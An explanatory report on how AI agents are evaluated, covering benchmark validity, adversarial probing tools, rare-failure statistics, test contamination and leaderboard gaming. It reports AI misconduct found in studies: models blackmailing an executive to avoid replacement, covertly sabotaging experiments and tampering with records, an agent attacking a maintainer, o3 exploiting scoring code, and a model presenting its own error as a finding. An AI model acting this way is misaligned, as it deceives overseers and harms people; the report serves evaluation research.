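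Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task, and more for a precise figure. Many tests of realistic work run each task only once because running and grading it is expensive. A single run per task shows a buyer how often the agent succeeded overall, but not how consistently it succeeds at the same task.

A tester can repeat a static test, for example by asking a model the same exam question eight times. A model whose answers vary is unlikely to be more dependable at work. But an agent's actions can also vary between runs. It may look up a customer's order before issuing a refund on one attempt, and issue the refund first on the next. A tester can see this only if the test lets the agent choose its own steps.

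### Passing the tests and doing the job

Software is the easiest place to compare an automatic score with a judgement of useful work, because other people have to accept the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agentic benchmark, takes reported problems from open-source projects and checks each fix with a set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review fixes written by AI agents. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

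The agents in that comparison dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be different today. They also couldn't revise their fixes in response to review comments, as human contributors usually do, and might have had more accepted if they could. In a smaller METR comparison from 2025, an agent's code passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of it was ready to use. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, which the automatic check didn't cover.

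*ProductWebBench* (2026) tests models on building and changing websites. Its static checks look only at whether the required elements are on the page, while its interactive checks test whether the page works when used. For example, a correctly labeled checkout button that does nothing when clicked could pass a static check but would fail an interactive one. When an interactive task passed the static check, it still failed the interactive check 29.5% of the time.

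In the same benchmark, scores were about 9 points lower on the static tasks than on the interactive ones, but this gap may reflect the type of work rather than the format. Of the 21 static tasks, 20 involved building something from scratch, which was the hardest part of the benchmark for 12 of the 13 models. Most of the 379 interactive tasks involved changing an existing site. The 29.5% figure avoids this problem because it comes from checking the same piece of work in both ways.

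Partial credit can also make a model's score look better than its work. On the decision tasks in *InteractiveWorld*, Kimi K3 achieved more of the required outcomes than Opus 4.8 (76.1% versus 72.4%) but completed fewer of the tasks (35% versus 50%), so it would have left more people with an unfinished job.

### Tests built from real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research. The tasks covered five areas. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

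Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues still count these as failures, because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

One serious mistake came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only that the report had a method, results and a conclusion would have missed the mistake.

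The 65% also excludes a task on making basic charts, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it makes the average a poor measure of how much of the original work AI can take over.

According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six newer models that Epoch tested in November met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the capabilities index. These results don't contradict the index, which ranks models against each other, so the best available model can still not be good enough to do the job alone.

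Epoch AI's first tests of this kind were small. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher there tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to AI models, which failed all of them. He proposed repeating such trials to track progress. He and the later teams judged the work partly by their own standards, so the results are directly relevant to Epoch but hard to reproduce elsewhere.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best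 agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out, so the best result has risen from 6 acceptable projects to 38, out of 240.

The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that popular models also scored low in a University of California, Berkeley, study, with results below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. That figure is several months old, and the much faster rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests it may already be out of date.

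By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model on OSWorld 2.0, an agentic benchmark of computer use. Lined up, these results look as if they measure the same thing at different levels of difficulty:

| Test | Model | Result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Performance on computer-use tasks |
| Epoch's work tasks, October 2026 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | Requirements met |
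| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 | 15.8% | Projects at least as good as a professional's |

The share of requirements an agent meets can't be compared directly with its automation rate, which is the share of projects a client would accept. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements on every project might have an automation rate of zero, because a client would find something wrong with each one. An agent that does 16% of projects perfectly and submits nothing for the rest would score only 16% on both measures, but would save a company more work.

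How well scores predict useful work also depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, two benchmarks that aim to cover the economy broadly, for choosing fields by their share of economic output or from an official list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This narrower selection is useful for deciding whether an expensive model is worth paying for, though a broad benchmark is better for estimating how much work AI could do. Neither kind is likely to include many refund requests, so a shop that wants AI to handle them would still have to run its own tests.

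### Why benchmark scores and useful work diverge

Narrow grading and unwritten requirements have the strongest evidence because researchers judged the same work by two standards. The maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, and the web pages that passed a static check often failed when a program used them. The agent, task and output stayed the same in both cases, so only the change in standard can explain the different results.

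Writing down more of the requirements would close some of this gap, but it is hard to list them all. Epoch gave the models many examples of its graphic style, and Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. Benchmark designers tend to favour clearly defined tasks because programs can grade them, so a high average score may be weak evidence of how well a model handles tasks that call for judgement.

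Missing context probably explains less of the gap in these trials. If it were the main cause, models given roughly the information a new employee gets should have come much closer to the standard. But a new employee can also ask colleagues questions and learn from earlier mistakes, while the models had a single attempt. Epoch's test therefore shows that the background information wasn't enough, but it didn't measure how well a model would do after a month of feedback.

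The results people get from an AI tool depend partly on their skill. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

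That result came from early-2025 tools. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, although the confidence interval included zero. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the follow-up understates the benefit. The first trial still shows that a company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them may be wrong about whether it saves any, so it should measure the time.

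The models worked alone at Epoch and on the Remote Labor Index, so users' lack of skill can't explain those results. But differences in user skill could still make a good model look useless in one office and valuable in another, and no benchmark score for the model will predict that.

The scaffold can also raise or lower a score without any change to the model. The rise on the Remote Labor Index came from newer models and stronger scaffolds together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang and colleagues separated the two better by giving three assistants a running memory of what they had seen while keeping the models and images the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall pass rate rose from 20.8% to 26.7%, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained less than two points each. Within that small overall gain, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose 15 points on the prevention and finding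 tasks but fell from 30% to 15% on helping blind and low-vision users.

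## What does adversarial probing find, and how often would it happen in ordinary use?

Tests of useful work measure how often an agent does a job properly, but a few hundred ordinary tasks are unlikely to include the rare case where it does something disastrous. Testers use adversarial probing to look for such cases.

### How people and programs probe a model

A tester picks a behaviour to look for, such as lying to a customer about a refund, and builds a situation in which the model might do it. The tester then talks to the model, adapting to its replies, and someone scores the transcript.

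Red teams usually probe systems by hand. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls red teaming powerful but often episodic, since a team may find a weakness in one version of a product and never test for it in the next. Bousetouane, whose company makes software for this purpose, wants experts to write the traps once and software to run them on every version. The software caught agents falsely claiming to have updated a record, which a program can check against the log of tool calls.

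A language model can also run these tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a tool called Petri in October 2025. An "auditor" model simulates the users and tools in a conversation with the tested model, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the conversations more realistic.

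*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that measures one chosen behaviour across many scenarios, rather than exploring what a model might do. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out how it might show up. It then writes scenarios and plays them out with the tested model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

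An elicitation rate depends heavily on the test set-up, so it can't be read directly as a failure rate. In one check, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish it from an ordinary model. The two models' scores differed by 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 when other models ran the same scenarios. In another check, the researchers ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when acting as judges. The order shifted considerably with the evaluator's reasoning effort, but Sonnet 4.5 came out least biased in nearly every configuration, so Bloom was better at identifying the least biased model than at giving a stable rate.

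The judge can also introduce errors. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated strongly with people's (0.86), although the team had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) showed judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed its instructions. When told that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told the opposite, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance largely fixed this for Opus 4.8, which then labelled 92.2% correctly. Judges from other developers made far fewer of these errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about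 values that Claude models tend to defend.

### Why a probe can't give a failure rate

A test made of ordinary tasks is a sample, however imperfect, of what the system will face, so its average is an estimate of something. A probe isn't a sample in this sense, because the tester kept the inputs that produced failures. It shows that a failure is possible. How often that failure happens in use depends on two things:

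failure rate = how often the situation comes up × how often the model fails when it does

At best, a probe measures how often a model fails in a given scenario, but the number of failures in ordinary use also depends on how often that scenario comes up. If a model fails in 96% of runs of a scenario that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, we should expect about 960 failures in ten million conversations. If the scenario comes up once in a billion, there will almost certainly be none. Running the scenario more times makes the 96% more precise but doesn't help us estimate how often the scenario comes up.

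An unsuccessful probe is also hard to interpret. Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate for one model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have produced the behavior.

### What a clean test rules out

Random samples of ordinary conversations avoid the selection problem, but they need to be enormous to say much about rare failures. If an agent fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

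(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 230,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The test just can't show it.

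The rule also assumes that the tested conversations resemble real ones, that they are independent, and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Conversations in AI testing are often not independent, because testers run the same scenario many times. If 1,000 conversations consist of 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and each scenario either always or never causes the failure, the test amounts to only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

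### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a test with no failures by estimating how likely each query is to produce a bad response. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a 1% chance of producing something harmful. The highest probabilities in a small test then give a rough estimate of the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

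The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The researchers turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They assume that at the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then set the share to 1/n to forecast the worst of n queries.

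The straight line implies that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the bad response, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. In natural logarithms, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by a third twice more gives forecasts of 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

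Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model generate 100,000 requests per substance, made forecasts from small sets of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst request in much larger, separate sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

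The forecasts' average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a typical factor of more than 1,000. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which can be minuscule. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

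The method also worked without attackers. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give its assistant. They then forecast the highest probability, across all the sets, that the model would choose a misaligned option in a multiple-choice question, such as resisting being switched off. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

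The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source and differ only in number. A shop could make that more plausible by testing with recorded customer requests, but attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working, and the method can't account for new kinds of attack. The largest sets of queries were also far smaller than the traffic of a popular chatbot. Still, the method is a promising way to extend a test of ordinary use to about a hundred times as many queries.

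### The dispute over agentic misalignment

The best-known results of automated probing come from a 2025 study by Anthropic on what it called agentic misalignment. The researchers gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon, and also that he is having an affair. In the main version, its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicts with the company's new direction. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive:

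| Model | Replacement threat and conflicting goal | Replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic had rewritten the scenario repeatedly to make two of its own Claude models more likely to misbehave. It had also closed off the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, and that nobody else with authority could be reached in time.

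In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argue that we can learn little from such scenarios about a model's propensity to misbehave or how common the behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a less contrived situation. They compare the work to experiments of the 1960s and 1970s on teaching sign language to apes, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They also suspect that a menacing story makes ordinary confusion look sinister. For example, a model instructed to recommend one dessert might waver after learning that another was better, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

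They also criticise studies of AI scheming for lacking control conditions, but that criticism applies less to this study. Anthropic's control versions are good evidence that the threat and the conflicting goal caused the blackmail. The controls don't show that a real threat or conflict would have the same effect if the model had more alternatives.

Anthropic concedes that it knew of no such case in real use and didn't expect these situations to be common. It also concedes that putting so many important facts side by side may have nudged the models into using them all. But it argues that the study was a search for early warnings, and that safety training should have prevented blackmail even here. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only from 96% to 37%. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also defends such tests,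 and proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own, so that researchers could compare contrived prompts with the ones businesses write.

The critics are right about frequency, and Anthropic is right that the training had a gap. The 96% figure would disprove a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its email assistant is to do so.

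Newer Claude models do much better on the original scenario. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the evaluation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a rate near zero for Sonnet 4.5. But these are the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. In situations very different from those in that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

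Lynch and colleagues therefore wrote new scenarios and used Petri to run each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1, while ten other models never acted covertly. In another scenario, a company founder asks for help that would hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

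DeepSeek V4 was among the models with no covert sabotage in the first scenario and was the worst in the second, so neither result measures how dangerous a model is in general. Twenty clean runs are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% in that exact scenario. Small changes to the story can also affect the result. In a third scenario, about leaking confidential safety results, Claude Opus 4.5 leaked more often in earlier drafts of the scenario that gave a human colleague a more active part. Lynch and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

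They do cite one related incident outside a test. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This is evidence that AI agents can try to coerce people outside invented scenarios. But one publicised case can't give a rate either, without a count of how many agents had their code rejected and didn't retaliate.

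### Prepared attacks and people who adapt

To check whether people can misuse a model, testers often send it a prepared set of attacks, each a single message. This is a static benchmark, however hostile the messages are. But a person can read a refusal and try a different attack.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) cites a study that ran human and automated attacks on the same defences. Against one defence, people succeeded 51.7% of the time and a combination of automated attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time. Relying on the automated result would have meant underestimating the human success rate by a factor of about six.

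The people in that study could spread an attack over several turns, so their advantage may come from the extra turns as well as from human ingenuity. *FERRET* (2026) helps separate the two because its attacker is always a program. That program succeeded in 27.4% of 1,000 examples that people checked, but in only 6% of single-turn ones. An older program succeeded in 4.8% of single-turn attacks. The number of turns seems to have mattered much more than which program was attacking, though the two sets of examples may have differed in other ways.

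*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the challenges it examined. Programs generally did better on tasks that called for systematic search, though people sometimes did better on tasks that called for a new idea. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that such comparisons are difficult because open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and because a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person.

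Attackers can try repeatedly, and an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts. A success rate per attempt therefore makes a system look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Testers would do better to report how often attackers succeed within a fixed amount of time or money.

### Which outcomes probing predicts

A shop that worries about refund fraud should probe its agent. Fraudsters, like the testers, will choose their words to get refunds they aren't owed and keep using whatever works, so the probe closely resembles real fraud attempts. If skilled testers can get an undeserved refund within a day, determined fraudsters probably can too. The shop learns less if the testers fail, because fraudsters will have more time.

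Probing is also useful for finding failures that the shop can't accept even once, such as revealing another customer's address. One confirmed case is enough reason to fix the agent before release, even if the shop doesn't know how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Adversarial probing doesn't measure how well an agent serves ordinary customers. An agent that refused every refund would block all fraudulent claims but also reject the valid ones. The shop needs a sample of ordinary requests to find out how many the agent settles correctly.

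In the NIST pilot, however, red teaming ranked the three example applications in the same order of risk as field testing did, while preset prompts did not. Applications that fail under red teaming may also tend to fail ordinary users, but three applications are too few to tell.

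## Does preparing for a test make its score less informative?

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, so the model's near-zero blackmail rate is weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere than the same rate would be for a model without that training. Employers and colleges have the same problem with people who prepare for tests. Psychologists use the term "coaching" for preparation aimed at raising a score, whether or not it also improves the underlying ability, and have measured its effects for decades.

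### How much people gain

Companies that coach students for the SAT, a US college admissions test, have promised gains of hundreds of points on sections scored from 200 to 800. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a survey of more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of whom had taken a coaching course outside school. Coached students also tend to study more on their own, so simply comparing them with uncoached students would overstate the course's effect. After several kinds of adjustment, the estimated gains from coaching were 6 to 12 points on the verbal section and 13 to 26 on maths, perhaps a quarter of what the companies claimed.

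The College Board, which owns the SAT, sponsored that survey. It also funded *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023), which followed 120,384 students through high school. Few families would pay for coaching before the low-stakes tests in ninth and tenth grade, so effective coaching should produce unusually large gains before the real SAT. But the gains were similar in both periods. Only 3.4% of students from better-off families and 1.1% from poorer ones improved more than expected.

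The College Board has an interest in showing that its test is hard to coach, but studies of a wider range of tests also find modest effects. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), enough to put a typical prepared student ahead of about 60% of unprepared ones.

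Retaking a test helps about as much. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of cognitive ability tests covering 134,436 people and also found an average gain of 0.26. The gain was larger when people received coaching or took the identical test again. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) found no further gains after the third attempt.

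### Do the gains reflect ability?

The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished three ways preparation can raise a score. It can teach the ability itself, make an unfamiliar test less confusing, or teach tricks that work only on the test. Of the three, only the tricks make the score a worse measure of the ability.

Some studies have found that test scores predict outcomes better after a retake, and others have found that they predict worse. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) studied 941 candidates who took a high-stakes ability test. Retest scores depended less on general mental ability and more on memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome that the first scores had predicted.

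*Can I Retake It?* (Van Iddekinge, Morgeson and colleagues, 2011) found the opposite for a job knowledge test that employees took for a promotion. Those who failed stayed in the same job, so the researchers had performance data on all 403 candidates and did not have to correct for range restriction. Among those who took the test twice, the second score correlated with later performance at 0.38 and the first at 0.27. An employee who fails a knowledge test can learn the material, which also helps on the job, whereas someone retaking an ability test has less to learn beyond the test itself.

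*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) found that second scores on a knowledge test were more valid predictors than first scores. But among people with the same passing score, those who had needed two attempts did worse in their later studies than those who had needed one. The same score can therefore indicate weaker later performance when it took two attempts, so anyone comparing scores would want to know how many attempts each one took.

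### When gains change the ranking

If coaching adds eight points to everyone's score on a hiring test with a validity of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 10 points, the ranking and the validity stay the same. Only an employer with a fixed pass mark would be misled.

If the gains vary from person to person and have nothing to do with ability or performance, they add noise. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Unrelated gains leave the covariance between score and performance alone but widen the spread of scores from s to √(s² + g²), where g is the standard deviation of the gains. The new validity is

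r′ = r / √(1 + (g/s)²)

With s = 10 and g = 5, the validity falls from 0.42 to about 0.38. An employer picking the top 50 of 100 candidates would get about 31 who perform above average instead of 32. Even quite uneven coaching therefore makes a hiring test only slightly less informative.

It does much more damage when the candidates are close together. The earlier example of a benchmark that correlates at 0.80 with useful work across all models, but only at 0.37 within a shortlist with 30% of the spread, shows the difference:

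| Standard deviation of gains | Hiring test (score spread 10) | All models (score spread 10) | Shortlist (score spread 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The last column assumes that preparation varies as much among the leading models as among all models. If their developers all prepare equally hard, the loss is smaller, but outsiders rarely know how hard a developer has prepared.

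Preparation can also make a score more informative. In a 1985 experiment on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for postgraduate applicants, Powers compared ten randomly assigned ways of preparing for a new section on analytical ability. The more time a group spent with the materials, the more strongly its members' scores correlated with their university grades. The question types were unfamiliar, and practice presumably removed score differences caused by confusion about them.

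### Seeing the questions

People gain more from practising on the exact test they will take than on a parallel version. Hao and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis that put the gains at 0.42 standard deviations for the same test and 0.23 for a parallel one. The AI equivalent is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Unlike human practice, contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers train on huge amounts of public text, and the model may be able to reproduce the questions word for word.

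One way to check for contamination is to write a new version of an old test. In 2024, Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and called its version GSM1k. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both sets. So contamination had raised some scores, but it didn't explain most of the best models' performance.

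A better-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with fixes that project maintainers often rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had chosen its 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three experts reviewing each candidate. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score.

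The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected working solutions because they lacked a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the description left out.

That percentage is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, a programmer who lacked it could score at most about 84%, only about three points above the best score at the time.

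A model that remembers the original fix can pass even a faulty test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. In its written reasoning on another task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the description did not explicitly require but the hidden tests did, and connected it to a later release of the software.

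GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them using leaked knowledge, that knowledge added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much contamination added overall. But near the top of this benchmark, a gain of a few points could easily come from memory instead of skill.

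### Drilling the format

Practice raises scores much more on some question types than on others. In an experiment from the early 1980s, about four hours of self-study with mailed materials raised scores on the GRE's analytical section by about 53 points on a 200–800 scale. The GRE's board responded by removing the two question types that were easiest to coach.

Developers can drill a format by training a model on tasks like those in the test, without using the actual questions. The leaderboard LMArena, long known as Chatbot Arena, provides a measured example. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so LMArena fits a score R to each model, using the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

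chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their decided votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different amounts of LMArena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the same source. When the share of LMArena data in the training mix rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

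Singh and colleagues interpret such gains as overfitting to the leaderboard. That may be right, but the prompts come from real users, so the training may also have made the models more useful to people with similar requests. A test drawn from the same source can't distinguish overfitting from this kind of improvement. The same ambiguity arises if a developer trains a customer-service agent on thousands of simulated refund conversations. The training may simply prepare the agent to handle a shop's refunds, provided the simulated customers resemble real ones.

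Access to the practice material is also unequal, like access to paid coaching. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all LMArena data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 models with downloadable weights. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and considered its own models under-represented there.

### Retaking the test and reporting the best score

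Many US colleges let applicants combine their best section scores from several sittings. *How Should Colleges Treat Multiple Admissions Test Scores?* (Mattern, Radunzel and colleagues, 2018) found that this method predicted first-year grades about as well as the other three ways of combining scores (r of about 0.40 for each), even though it might seem to inflate scores. Students who retook the test also got better grades than their scores alone would predict, perhaps because retaking it reflects persistence, and combining their best section scores partly accounted for this.

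Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, publishing only the best of ten versions raised the expected score by about 100 points.

Luck accounts for less of such a gain when each version gets more votes. Between evenly matched models, the random error in a score is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore score about 13 points too high with 3,000 votes each, and about 70 points too high with 100 votes each. Assuming a normal distribution, a gain of 100 points from only ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores. With thousands of votes per version, a spread that large would have to come mostly from real differences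 in how much voters like each one.

LMArena disputed the simulation and some of the study's figures, and said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, not the highest score from private testing. This rule removes the effect of luck if the published score comes from new votes. A developer can still search for whatever style voters prefer, which may or may not make the model more useful.

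A developer can also submit a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on LMArena for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download placed 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the first version was customised. The second-place ranking therefore didn't measure the model people could download, whereas an SAT retake still tests the student who will attend college.

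The researchers also found that LMArena had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model compares AI systems that were never matched directly through the opponents they share, so the comparison becomes less reliable if those opponents disappear or the kinds of prompt change over time. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing all private results permanently and limiting each developer to a set number of private versions, such as three at a time.

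### Cheating the scorer

Human coaching can include tricks that exploit flaws in the questions, such as ruling out answers with a certain wording. But an AI agent that can run programs can sometimes access the answer key during the test, which students normally can't do.

In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing mechanism. It would have received the score of a very fast program without having written one.

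An agent can also pass without trying to cheat. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. If a developer trains an agent on such tasks, the agent earns a reward for doing nothing whenever the database is supposed to stay unchanged, and it may become more likely to do nothing.

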